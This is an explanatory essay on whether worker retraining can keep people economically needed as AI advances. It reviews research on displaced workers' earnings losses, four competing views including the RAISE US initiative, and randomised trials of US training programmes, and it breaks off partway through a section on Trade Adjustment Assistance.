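# Can Retraining Keep People Economically Needed as AI Advances?

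## Job loss, retraining and bargaining power

Retraining, or "reskilling", means teaching a worker the skills of a different job. Governments have offered it as an answer to automation for more than sixty years. In the United States, it began on a large scale with the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which enrolled 1.9 million people between 1963 and 1972 (Jacobs, 2025, *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*). Men mostly trained as machinists, car mechanics or welders, and women mostly trained for clerical work, which is now among the work most exposed to automation by artificial intelligence (AI). Today, governments, companies and charities propose retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI. Judging that proposal requires knowing what people lose along with a job and how to tell whether a course restored any of it.

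### What a lost job costs

A displaced worker is someone who has permanently lost a job through a layoff, a plant closure or the disappearance of the work, usually after holding the job for some years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost a job they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66 percent of them were working again.

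Lower earnings after a layoff do more damage than the months without work. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) followed the quarterly pay of workers in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. It compared people who had left a firm after six or more years there with similar people who stayed employed. The firms were shedding a large part of their workforce at the time, so few of those who left could have lost their jobs through poor work. Six years after the layoff, the displaced workers still earned 25 percent less than expected, and the gap had barely narrowed since the third year. *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers’ Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2011) reviewed the wider evidence and put the typical loss for long-tenured workers at 15 to 25 percent of annual earnings for the rest of their working lives.

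Their example is a forty-year-old earning $48,000 who spends a year out of work and then takes a job paying $12,000 less. The year without work costs her about $37,000 after unemployment benefits. The lower pay costs her $228,000 by retirement, roughly 85 percent of her total loss. Workers who spent longer in their old job lose more, while minimum-wage workers lose little in the long run because their next job pays about the same.

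*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, attributes the much lower pay in displaced workers' new jobs mainly to skills that have value in only one place. Knowing a company's machines, products and people is worth little to another company, and workers who also change industry lose the value of what they knew about the old one. Many firms also fill senior posts by promotion, so an experienced outsider may have to start again near the bottom.

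New technology deepens the fall in earnings that follows job loss. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, tracked the skills employers asked for in online job ads and attributed 45 percent of that fall to technological change. New openings in a worker's old occupation demand skills the worker does not have, so the worker moves to an occupation that still uses the old skills but pays less for them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists found a similar pattern in four decades of American data. Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of people displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

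Economists disagree about how much of the earnings lost after a layoff has to do with skills. Some firms pay everyone more than their rivals pay for the same work, and a worker laid off by such a firm loses that premium too. *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied people in Washington State who lost long-held jobs around the Great Recession. Five years later, they earned 16 percent less than people who had kept theirs. The lost premium explained only about a quarter of the fall in hourly pay, and the paper attributes most of the loss to skills, or to the end of a job that had suited the worker unusually well. The premium appears to matter more in Europe. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied one method to seven sets of national records. According to a summary by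 VATT, a Finnish research institute, it found that 50 to 90 percent of wage declines came from moves to lower-paying firms. Retraining can replace outdated skills, but it does not by itself get anyone back into a firm that pays above the going rate.

Researchers also dispute the size of the loss. The Pennsylvania study compared displaced workers with people who kept the same employer for the whole period, and most later studies, including the Washington one, did much the same. Krolikowski (2016), in *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers*, objects that some people who keep their job this year will lose it later, and that leaving them out of the comparison attributes the effects of all a displaced worker's later job losses to the first one. He instead compared people who lost a job in a given year with people who did not lose one that year, whatever happened to either group in other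 years. In the same survey data, the usual method gave a loss of about 25 percent after ten years, and his gave about 5 percent.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The larger one is the gap between a displaced worker and someone with a secure job, which retraining would have to close to make up the worker's full loss. But if Krolikowski is right, much of that gap comes from losing jobs repeatedly, so a job that lasts may matter as much as a new trade.

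Workers seem to lose less when their occupation declines slowly than when they are laid off. Barth, Hoen and colleagues (2026), in *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States*, followed 2.4 million Americans from 2000 to 2020. Those who began in an occupation that later shrank by a quarter or more earned about 5 percent less in total than others. That average includes many people who were never laid off, so it is a poor guide to how a sudden job loss would affect the same workers.

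### What retraining consists of

Retraining takes very different forms. Classroom courses, often at community colleges (public two-year colleges), teach a particular trade in anything from a few weeks to two years. In subsidised on-the-job training, an employer hires and teaches the worker while the government pays part of the cost. An apprenticeship combines paid work with formal instruction, usually over several years. Some displaced workers go back for a full degree. Sector-based programmes screen applicants, teach them a short course designed with employers in one local industry, and help them find jobs. Public provision varies widely by place. According to Jacobs, classroom training reaches 14 percent of participants in one American state and 96 percent in another, and health care and transport are the most common destinations.

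Job search assistance offers counselling, help with CVs and referrals to employers, but teaches no new occupation. It is cheap and can get people back to work sooner, but if 85 percent of a long-tenured worker's loss comes after the next job starts, shortening the search by a few weeks cannot recover much of it. Official "training" programmes often consist largely of such help. Jacobson and colleagues describe a Texas trial in the 1980s in which 62 percent of the men and half of the women received only job search assistance.

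A year of ordinary schooling raises later earnings by roughly 10 percent. If retraining works about as well, a worker whose pay has fallen 20 percent needs about two academic years of it to make up the loss. Jacobson and colleagues give the example of a man whose pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000. At the 7 percent annual return typical of schooling, regaining $5,000 a year takes an investment of about $70,000, perhaps $30,000 in teaching and $40,000 in wages forgone during 20 months of study. Public programmes have typically spent about a tenth of that. On the same reasoning, a course costing $3,000 might be a good investment and still raise pay by only 2 or 3 percent.

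### Why "70 percent found work" proves nothing

Suppose a college runs a six-month course for laid-off office workers. A hundred people take it, and a year later 70 of them have jobs. The college advertises a 70 percent success rate.

Now suppose that 200 people had applied for the hundred places and the college had drawn lots. Of the hundred who lost the draw, 68 also have jobs a year later. The course would then have put only two extra people in work, and with groups this small even that difference could be luck. If 80 of those who lost the draw had found jobs, the course would have done harm despite the same 70 percent figure, perhaps because its students stopped looking for work while they studied.

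A randomised trial decides by lot who is offered a training programme. The people who lose the draw are the control group, and because they are similar to those who win, their results show what would have happened without the programme. Without a lottery, researchers look for a quasi-experiment, in which rules or circumstances happen to divide people much as a lottery would, or they match each trainee with an untrained person of the same age, schooling and work history. They then measure the earnings gain from training as the difference in pay between trainees and the control group.

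Jacobs notes that in 2023, 70 percent of people who had left the main US federal workforce programmes were employed in the second and fourth quarters afterwards, but the official statistics include no control group. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 67.6 percent of all workers displaced in 2023–25 had jobs by January 2026, whether or not they had trained. The small gap is not meaningful because the groups are too different: federal participants mostly have low incomes, and many never lost a steady job. Still, 70 percent is about what one might see if the programmes had no effect.

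### Who trains, and when

Displaced workers who retrain differ from those who don't even before training starts, which makes it difficult to compare the two groups fairly. Jacobson and colleagues studied 65,000 people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s, about 15 percent of whom completed at least one community college course around that time. Those who took courses were better educated than the rest, and a larger share of them came from shrinking industries. Yet they had earned no more than the others before losing their jobs, which was low for their level of schooling. A researcher who matched people on schooling alone would therefore be comparing workers with different past earnings.

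Age matters too, for a reason that a little arithmetic brings out. Training pays for a person if

*d* × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*N*) / *r* − *C* > 0

where *d* is the yearly gain in pay, *N* the number of working years left, *r* the interest rate and *C* the cost, including wages lost while studying. The fraction converts *N* years of gains into their value today. Take a course that costs $10,000 and adds $2,000 a year, with interest at 2 percent. It is worth about $40,000 to a thirty-year-old with 35 working years ahead, and $15,700 to a fifty-year-old with 15. The fifty-year-old would need a gain of about $3,900 a year to have as much reason to enrol.

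People who enrol in retraining tend to be those who expect the most from it. Even a sound estimate of their gains may therefore overstate what the next hundred thousand people would gain if a government paid them to enrol. In the Goldman Sachs analysis in Lichtenberg's report, displaced workers who took vocational or technical programmes within three years saw about two percentage points more wage growth over the following decade. They had chosen to enrol, so some of that extra growth may reflect the kind of people who enrol rather than the training itself.

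Estimates of what training does for pay can also mislead because people often enrol after a bad year, when their hours have shrunk or their job has gone. Economists call the drop in pay just before enrolment Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in the 1970s. For example, a woman who normally earns $40,000 might make $28,000 in the year before her course and $37,000 in the year after. A before-and-after comparison credits the course with $9,000. But if similar workers who had the same bad year and took no course recovered to $36,000, the course added $1,000. Comparing her with people whose pay stayed at $40,000 throughout would make the course seem to have cut her pay by $3,000.

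The same problem arises in measuring pay losses from layoffs. In Pennsylvania, workers' pay began to fall about three years before they lost their jobs. Jacobson and colleagues calculated that using only the final year's pay as the baseline would have made the estimated loss nearly 50 percent smaller.

### Bargaining power

Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose something if you refused. How much each side would lose depends on its alternatives. Suppose a payroll clerk earns $30 an hour, her best offer elsewhere is $26, and her employer could pay an agency $34 for the same work. Any wage between $26 and $34 suits both of them better than parting. Where they settle depends on things like her savings and how badly the employer needs this month's payroll done.

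Then software becomes available that does the work for the equivalent of $10 an hour. The employer will no longer pay more than $10 and she will not work for less than $26, so the job ends. If she retrains and a dental clinic offers her $32, her alternative has improved, but her old employer's alternative is still the $10 software. Her pay at the clinic will in turn depend on what it would cost the clinic to manage without her.

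A worker's alternatives depend on things that researchers can partly measure. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) rate American occupations on workers' savings, age, local population density and how well their skills transfer to other jobs. They warn that the evidence behind these ratings comes mostly from local layoffs, where related occupations stayed healthy. If AI reached a whole cluster of related occupations at once, a worker's personal advantages would matter less than whether jobs existed at all. The clerk's $26 offer is exposed to this risk because it came from another payroll office, which can buy the same software.

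A firm can usually replace one clerk, but before payroll software it could not run a payroll without any clerks. Clerks as a group, or a union acting for them, therefore had bargaining power that no single clerk had. Cheap software weakens the bargaining power of the group as well as the individual.

Having a job, having a well-paid job and being hard to replace are different conditions, though people often confuse them. Two-thirds of the recently displaced Americans had a job by January 2026. Among those back in full-time work who reported their old pay, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent two years earlier. Neither figure measures how hard these workers are to replace. The Pennsylvania workers had been well paid for years, but when their firms shrank, the firms could do without them and nobody else would pay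 them as much. Conversely, a village's only night carer may be very hard to replace and still earn little if she has nowhere else to work.

Studies of retraining mostly measure the first two conditions, because administrative records include employment and pay. Whether people stay economically needed, and perhaps keep their political influence as a result, depends on the third. The question is whether retraining can keep moving enough people into work that employers would be worse off without, given the speed and gains that programmes have achieved so far, while AI keeps getting better at that work too.

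## Four views of what retraining can do

There are roughly four views on whether retraining can keep people economically needed as AI advances. Some people believe that better retraining can keep most workers in demand. Others expect retraining to help some people a little, and would rely mainly on income support. Many economists expect employers to go on needing people whether or not anyone retrains them. Some researchers think AI could eventually do nearly all work, in which case no skill would protect anyone for long. Several people hold parts of more than one view.

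### Better retraining can move people into new work

In the United States, this view now has a well-funded organisation behind it. On June 25, 2026, Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was commerce secretary under President Biden, and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a non-profit that works with states and employers to help workers change jobs. Its main partners at launch were Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reported that the group started with more than $500 million. Allen (2026), in *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*, reported that by late October Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had joined, and commitments had passed $735 million, towards a goal of $1 billion.

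*Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (Rockefeller Foundation, 2026) describes four areas of work. RAISE US will help governors set up apprenticeships and short courses that match employers' openings, and will encourage them to fund training according to how many people get jobs rather than how many enrol. A coalition of employers will help design pilots, including some that move a company's own workers into new roles. The group will also fund training providers. A policy lab, which takes no corporate money, will test ideas for supporting workers and discouraging layoffs. The group wants to try wage insurance, for example, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The first states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In Arkansas, RAISE US supports an AI system that points jobseekers to courses and employers. In Maryland, it plans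 to help displaced workers start businesses.

Raimondo (2026) had already given much of the reasoning in *America Cannot Withstand the Economic Shock That's Coming*. Raimondo argues that AI will end or change many jobs, but that plenty of work for people will remain or appear. Employers are the first to learn which skills that work requires. Past retraining programmes disappointed because colleges were paid for enrolment rather than results, few adults can go a year without wages, and investors often reward companies for layoffs. If governments and employers remove those obstacles, displaced workers can move quickly into work that AI does not do or that it makes more productive.

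Raimondo prefers short courses for jobs that employers are trying to fill, and rejects "generic reskilling that pushes people into completely new roles and industries." When she was commerce secretary, her department found that new American chip plants lacked people for tool maintenance, electrical engineering and pipe fitting. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then pressed colleges to create short certificates in those skills. For a mid-career accountant who loses her job to AI, Raimondo suggests a four-month course and temporary wage insurance instead of another master's degree.

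In an interview for Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* (2026), she gave call-centre workers and accountants as examples of people who might need new jobs, and listed shortages of doctors, nurses, teachers, factory workers and tradespeople. Most of those jobs are very different from accounting. A short course might move an accountant into a related office job, but AI may soon be able to do that job too. Nursing may last longer, but it takes the kind of long training that, as she says herself, most adults cannot afford.

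Raimondo concedes that American workforce programmes have a poor record, but argues that crises make larger changes possible. She cites the G.I. Bill, which sent millions of veterans to school after the Second World War. The bill shows that a government can pay for education at that scale. But most of those veterans were young, and many studied for years, so it is weak evidence that four-month courses would work for fifty-year-olds.

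She also says she does not know what will work. "I'm not launching this with a solution," she told PBS in Nawaz and Merchant's *Nonprofit aims to help displaced workers as businesses adopt artificial intelligence*. Even $1 billion would be only about $300 for each of the 3.3 million long-tenured workers who lost jobs in 2023–25, so RAISE US could not pay for mass retraining. Its money is meant to cover the risk of trying new policies. Raimondo hopes that if millions of people lose their jobs within a few years, Congress will be able to copy whatever has worked in the states.

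Some economists share her belief that workers can adapt. Susan Athey of Stanford said on a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2025) podcast that managing the changes AI brings was "perfectly possible" in economic terms. She worried about whether people and governments would cooperate well enough to do it.

### Retraining helps some people a little, so income support must do more

Julian Jacobs, who studies AI policy at Google DeepMind and is a doctoral student at Oxford, thinks retraining's record in the United States justifies low expectations. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, he argues that governments should start by assuming that public retraining will not be a useful response to AI, and then look for ways to improve it.

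Jacobs attributes the poor record partly to obstacles that keep people from enrolling. Some cannot pay for transport or childcare, and some are too close to retirement to want a new trade. Those who do enrol struggle to choose among the roughly 7,000 training providers and 75,000 courses that the main federal scheme funds. The providers must guess which skills employers will want in a few years, and AI makes that harder. Most displaced workers can find some work, he argues, but they struggle to find work that is secure and well paid. Even a good course may not lead to such a job, because there may not be enough of them for everyone who retrains.

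David Autor, an economist at MIT, told the comedian Jon Stewart in a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post that people rarely make big career changes in mid-adulthood, such as from programmer to nurse. He said that occupations decline over a generation as younger people choose other work, and that if the decline is faster, many of the people already in the occupation get left behind.

The case for income support follows from these limits and from the size of the loss. The forty-year-old from the previous section loses $12,000 a year when her pay falls from $48,000 to $36,000. If a course raised her new pay by a tenth, she would gain $3,600 a year and still be $8,400 short. Wage insurance that covered half of that gap would pay her another $4,200 a year for as long as it lasted. Retraining would be worth having, but the insurance would replace more of her lost pay.

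RAISE US also wants to test wage insurance, so the two camps differ mainly over which measure to rely on most. Not everyone who is wary of big programmes wants large payments instead. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that because AI will affect workers unevenly, policies should be targeted and able to change over time rather than sweeping.

Money may also be a poor substitute for work. Autor, who advises RAISE US, argues in Mounk's *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can't Heal* that a cheque cannot make up for lost dignity. Raimondo opposes a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for much the same reason. This objection applies less to wage insurance, which goes only to people who have taken a new job.

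### People will stay needed with or without programmes

Some economists think that demand for human work will last, and that this matters far more than any training programme. They give three main reasons, each of which could hold without the others.

One view relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if the better performer has something more valuable to do. The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to AI in 2024 in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but still thinks most people could have well-paid jobs. According to Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, people have limited time and AI has limited computing power. Suppose the computing power AI needs for a day's bookkeeping could earn $1,000 designing drugs. A firm would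 have to pay about $1,000 to use it for bookkeeping, so it would rather pay a bookkeeper $300, even if AI kept better books.

A Yale economist whose work Fortune (2026) described goes further, arguing that once AI can do everything, computing will go to the problems that matter most for growth. People will then keep many of the less important jobs, he argues, because nobody will think automating them is worth the computing.

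Bottlenecks are the second reason. Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, explains in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks* (2026) that when machines speed up some tasks, the remaining slow ones hold back the whole process, and people who can do them become more valuable. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced a million times faster, because other parts of the research take as long as before. Jones would like AI to be extremely good at whatever it takes over, because prices would then fall and people could buy more. His nightmare is mediocre AI that puts people out of work while saving companies only a little money.

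The third reason is that customers often want a person. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments for more than a decade, and the United States still has 1.9 million waiters, as Adam Ozimek notes in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*. The player piano dates from 1895, and bars still hire pianists. A reader replied that although the number of American musicians has grown since 1900, there are only about half as many per person. So customers' preference for people can preserve an occupation even as it shrinks relative to the population.

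Alex Imas, another economist, makes the broader claim in *What will be scarce?* that AI will make standard goods cheap and leave people with more to spend. He expects them to spend much of it on what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a person's involvement, as in nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy and hospitality. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford and the research group Epoch, objects that inventors keep creating new things to buy that need no human involvement. He points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend close to nothing on human performers.

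If any of these reasons holds widely enough, people will stay needed even if every retraining programme fails. Retraining might still help them move to new work sooner or with less hardship, and Jones himself lists it among the policies that help workers change jobs. Ozimek admits that even if demand for human work lasts, change could come so fast that people move from one automated career into another that AI then takes over.

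### If AI can do nearly all work, no skill protects bargaining power

The payroll clerk in the previous section could recover from losing her job to cheap software because a dental clinic still needed people. If AI and robots could do the clinic's work just as cheaply, along with the work in every other place that might hire her, another course would not help. Even if she learned it perfectly, employers could get any work she offered for less.

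People who hold this view accept the theory of comparative advantage but doubt that it guarantees much. No economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay that anyone can live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than before cars. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.) If computing became so plentiful that a day's bookkeeping needed only $5 worth, nobody would pay a bookkeeper much more than $5 a day for the same work. Hiring people also has costs beyond wages. As *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* points out, we don't employ chimpanzees, because communicating with them and training them would cost more than their work is worth.

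*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human advantage as shrinking to physical work and work whose results are hard to measure. People would keep some value as checkers, because mistakes in unchecked AI work can be expensive. But AI is getting better at measuring results and at predicting what would happen in the physical world, so the paper treats even these advantages as temporary.

People would lose more than pay. In industrial economies, wages gave most households their share of what the economy produced, and jobs gave them status and routine. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that AGI could weaken both, but that people's worth never depended on the market for their labour. Imas says that Autor and fellow economist Neil Thompson have considered a similar future, in which human expertise loses its economic value. Societies would then need new ways to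 share income and keep democracy stable without relying on a labour market.

A focus on retraining might hide such a change as it happened. RAISE US plans to judge itself by whether workers get and keep good jobs. Each year's trainees could meet that standard while AI took over one occupation after another and employers needed fewer people overall. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* looks instead at how many jobs there will be, what they will pay, how much bargaining power workers will have, and who will own the AI systems that produce the wealth.

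Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) notes that some of the money for RAISE US comes from companies that build AI systems. The group does keep company money out of its policy lab, and it is looking at changes to corporate taxes. But when Safian pointed out that its plan included neither a basic income nor government ownership of AI companies, Raimondo said only that she opposed a basic income and was not committed to any particular solution.

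### Where the views disagree

The four views disagree on five questions. Some depend heavily on one answer, while others could survive either.

| Question | Better retraining | Income support first | People stay needed | AI does nearly all work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do programmes raise earnings? | Yes, if employers help design them | A little, for some people | Either answer | Either answer |
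| Can the good ones grow? | Yes, to millions of people | Not enough to do most of the work | Either answer | Either answer |
| Are they fast enough? | Yes | Not for many mid-career workers | Either answer, if people can change jobs without them | Not in the end |
| Will enough work remain? | Yes, at decent pay | Enough for payments to top up wages | Yes, even if AI can do most tasks | No |
| Does power depend on work? | Either answer | Not entirely | Either answer, while work lasts | Largely, yes |

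Randomised trials can settle much of the argument over whether programmes raise earnings. Raimondo already grants that many ordinary courses underperformed, so it would take weak results from courses that employers helped design to refute her. Trials cannot show whether AI will eventually do nearly all work, because every trial so far took place in an economy that still needed people for most things. A course that raises pay today may be no use in fifteen years.

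A small programme can succeed for reasons that disappear when it grows. A hospital with 50 vacancies can hire 50 trainees. If a college trains 5,000 people for the same hospital, most will need jobs elsewhere, and some of those the hospital hires will take jobs that other workers would have had. Better retraining can expand only if many employers have many vacancies, so its supporters' hopes depend partly on how much work remains.

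Speed includes both how quickly someone can retrain and how long the new job lasts. In the earlier example, a course cost $10,000 and added $2,000 a year to pay. At 2 percent interest, the course takes a little over five years to pay for itself. If AI takes over the new job after four years, the worker loses money even though the course delivered what its designers promised.

The Yale economist expects average wages to be higher after AGI if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, but he also expects labour's relative role in the economy to shrink. Imas, too, accepts that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, may fall. Workers could then earn more than they do now even as the people who own the machines depend on them less.

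The hardest of the five questions is whether that would cost them political power. Jones thinks that if machines did everything, there would be so much wealth that the remaining problem would be sharing it, which governments could do. He doubts that voters would tolerate a handful of people owning everything. Ozimek also calls redistribution a political problem rather than an economic one. Someone who expects AI to do nearly all work might answer that the politics is the hard part, because people who aren't needed as workers have less bargaining power if the payments stop.

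Raimondo's warning to business leaders also relies on people having power outside work. She told Safian that if a few people become trillionaires while unemployment soars, there will be riots and laws to stop AI, and companies will lose customers because "people still buy things". Her argument depends on people who lose their jobs still having enough votes, spending money and capacity for unrest to make companies and governments listen.

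## What ordinary public retraining achieves

Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962 to help workers who had lost their jobs to machines. Few such losses appeared, and the programme soon served mainly poor people who struggled to find steady work (Barnow and Smith, *Employment and Training Programs*, 2015). The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 kept that focus in its main programme, added one for displaced workers, and gave business people a majority on the councils that guided local services. The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 opened one-stop job centres to everyone, but only people who had not found work with cheaper help could get a training voucher. The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 dropped that condition and required partnerships with local industries.

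The Department of Labor has paid for large randomised trials of the 1982 and 1998 programmes, but many participants were poor or had patchy work histories. Much of the best American evidence on people who lost steady jobs comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a separate and more generous scheme for workers whose jobs were lost to imports or moved abroad.

### A small gain for adults in the 1980s

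Between November 1987 and September 1989, 20,601 people in 16 local areas applied for help under the 1982 act and entered a lottery for it. They were poor adults aged 22 or over, and people aged 16 to 21 who had left school. According to the Upjohn Institute's *The National JTPA Study* (1993), those who lost the lottery could not use the programme for 18 months, while the winners got its ordinary services. Staff recommended classroom training for 44 percent of the women and about a quarter of the men. They recommended subsidised on-the-job training or help with finding work for nearly half the men. *Job Training Partnership Act* (1996), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, put the typical stay at three to four months and the cost at about $2,400 a person.

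Many people who won a place never took it up, so the researchers calculated the average gain both per person offered a place and per person who enrolled. The second figure is 60 to 70 percent larger because it divides the same total among fewer people. In its 1993 report on the first 18 months, the U.S. Department of Labor put the gain for adult women at $539 per woman offered a place, or $873 per woman who enrolled. The larger figure assumes that women who never enrolled did not benefit from the programme. About half of the people who never enrolled had some contact with it, so the true gain per enrolled woman is probably somewhere between the two figures.

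| Group | Earnings over 18 months, per person offered a place | Larger than chance would explain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adult women | $539 more (7.2%) | Yes |
| Adult men | $550 more (4.5%) | No |
| Young women | $182 less (2.9%) | No |
| Young men | $854 less (7.9%) | Yes |

The men's gain was as large in dollars as the women's, but fewer men took part, so it could more easily be due to chance. Almost all of the young men's loss came from the quarter who had been arrested since turning 16, and the department had doubts about the size of that group's loss.

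By 30 months the gains for adults had grown. Olson (1994), in *Young Dropouts Benefit Little From J.T.P.A., Study Finds*, reported that women who took part had earned 15 percent ($1,837) more than the control group, and men 8 percent ($1,599) more. The women's gain came to only about $60 a month but still exceeded the cost of the training. Young men who took part earned slightly less than the control group and young women slightly more, but neither difference was significant.

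GAO matched the trial's participants to their social security records and found that men and women who had been offered a place still earned more than the control group in the fifth year, but the gain was not statistically significant for any group. People who say the programme had no lasting effect can cite that lack of significance. Men earned roughly $300 to $500 a year more than the control group, though after the third year GAO could no longer rule out chance. Women earned $300 to $600 a year more in each of the first four years and about $400 more in the fifth.

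The Labor Department reasonably objected that GAO had put too much weight on significance tests for one group in one year. Pay varies so much from person to person that such tests can easily miss a gain of $400. By the fifth year, young men offered a place were earning about $800 more than the control group, and even that difference could have been due to chance. Control group members could also join the programme after 18 months, and many had found training elsewhere, which would have narrowed the gap. The records are therefore about as consistent with a small lasting gain as with one that faded.

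The trial found roughly no benefit for young people and small gains for adults, though it is often remembered as showing no effect. The program was inexpensive, and it did not lift many of the adults out of poverty. In the fifth year, the women who had been offered a place earned about $6,600 on average, and 69 percent of them had some paid work, compared with 67 percent of the control group.

### Training and staff help in the 2010s

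The trial of the 1998 programme was more representative of the country. According to Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, researchers drew local areas at random from nearly all those in the mainland United States. Twenty-eight took part, including two that replaced areas that did not. More than 35,000 people entered the trial between November 2011 and April 2013, when unemployment was high but falling and the programme's funding was at its lowest in more than a decade.

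A lottery put each person into one of three groups. The first group could use everything the programme offered: basic services such as job listings and workshops, one-to-one help from staff, and funded training. The second could use everything except the training, and the third could use only the basic services, which are open to everybody. These limits lasted 15 months. Comparing pairs of groups separates the effect of funded training from the effect of staff help, which the 1980s trial had largely mixed together.

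| What the group could use | Share who took any training in 30 months | Average earnings over 30 months, from surveys | Average earnings over 36 months, from employers' records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic services, staff help and funded training | 50% | $39,528 | $46,509 |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% | $43,211 | $47,960 |
| Basic services only | 34% | about $36,100 | about $44,700 |

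The share who trained makes the earnings figures hard to interpret. People in the other two groups could still pay for a course themselves or find another grant. The 1998 act required everyone to use other public money first, above all Pell grants, which help poorer students pay for college. By the calculations Barnow and Smith report, Pell grants put about $8.2 billion into occupational degrees and certificates in 2011–12, far more than the programme's own budget. Only 31 percent of the group with full access took a course with programme money in the first 15 months. Some did not qualify, some could not afford to stop working, and some local areas ran out of funds.

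So the trial compared a group in which half trained with a group in which two-fifths did, rather than trainees with non-trainees. If a course added $1,000 a quarter to the pay of everyone who took it, and nine more people in every hundred took one, the group's average pay would rise by only $90 a quarter. In the trial's survey data, even a gap of about $370 a quarter was too small to distinguish from chance.

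With that limit in mind, the results for training are poor. Over the first year, people with access to funded training earned about $650 a quarter less than those with staff help alone, probably because more of them were studying instead of working, which economists call the lock-in effect. By the tenth quarter they had nearly caught up, earning $5,244 compared with $5,435 for those with staff help alone. Over the whole period they earned $3,684 less according to the surveys and $1,451 less according to employers' records, but neither gap was statistically significant.

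The records do show them earning slightly more in the third year, by $149 a quarter, though that could also be chance. Mathematica estimates, on plausible assumptions, that the effect on people who took a funded course could be about three times the effect of offering one. That would make the third-year gain about $450 a quarter for each person who took one, which would be well worth having if it were real. Mathematica calls the evidence on training inconclusive, but its best guess is that the training did not raise earnings within the period and cost both trainees and taxpayers more than it returned.

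Mathematica thinks a later gain is unlikely, because trainees typically finished about eight months after entering the trial, and earlier studies that found gains for similar people mostly found them within three years. There were also signs that the courses were a poor match for local jobs. Only 41 percent of people who trained for a particular occupation found work in it, and about one trainee in five left a course without finishing. This mismatch partly explains the interest in sector-based training, which employers help to design.

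Staff help did better. In surveys, people who could use it earned $7,100 more over 30 months than those limited to basic services, or 20 percent. In employers' records, the gain was $3,300 over three years, or 7 percent. The records miss self-employment, most farm work and cash jobs, which the surveys include. But the records cover everyone in the trial, while the surveys depend on who replies and what they remember. The smaller figure looks safer, especially since people in the staff-help group got, on average, only 27 minutes more one-to-one help than the others.

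People with access to staff help also had more assessments of their skills and more help with costs such as transport. Those who trained at their own expense were more likely to choose a vocational course and earn a certificate, perhaps because a counsellor had advised them. The help cost so little that it paid for itself by either measure, with a net benefit of between $3,000 and $8,500 a person. That estimate does not account for crowding out, in which one person gets a job that another worker would otherwise have had. Even with access to staff help, a fifth of the group were out of work at the end of the study, and household incomes averaged about $30,000 a year.

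The programme had a separate budget for displaced workers, and Mathematica found broadly the same pattern for them as for the other adults. The two data sources give different results for training, however. In the surveys, displaced workers with access to funded courses earned slightly less in the last two quarters than those without it. In the employers' records they earned about 10 percent more, $5,900 a quarter against $5,374. That difference would make up a useful part of a typical displaced worker's lost earnings, but it too could be due to chance.

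Two earlier non-randomised studies of the same programme found no effect of training on displaced workers' earnings two or more years after they enrolled. Other adults did gain, within four quarters in one study and seven in the other. Mathematica suspects that the studies overstated these gains, because the people who enrol may be those who stand to benefit most. If so, the lack of any measured gain for displaced workers is more discouraging.

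### Displaced workers and Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance began in 1962 and has run in its current form since 1974. When a plant cuts jobs because of imports, or because production has moved abroad, the workers, their employer, their union or a state job centre can petition the Department of Labor. If an official approves the petition, everyone the plant laid off within a three-year window qualifies. The government then pays for up to three years of training and extends unemployment benefits for as long as the worker studies. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, puts the average support at about $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year in benefits, typically for two years, or about $50,000 a person. Even after inflation, that is far more than the $2,400 a person in the 1980s programme.

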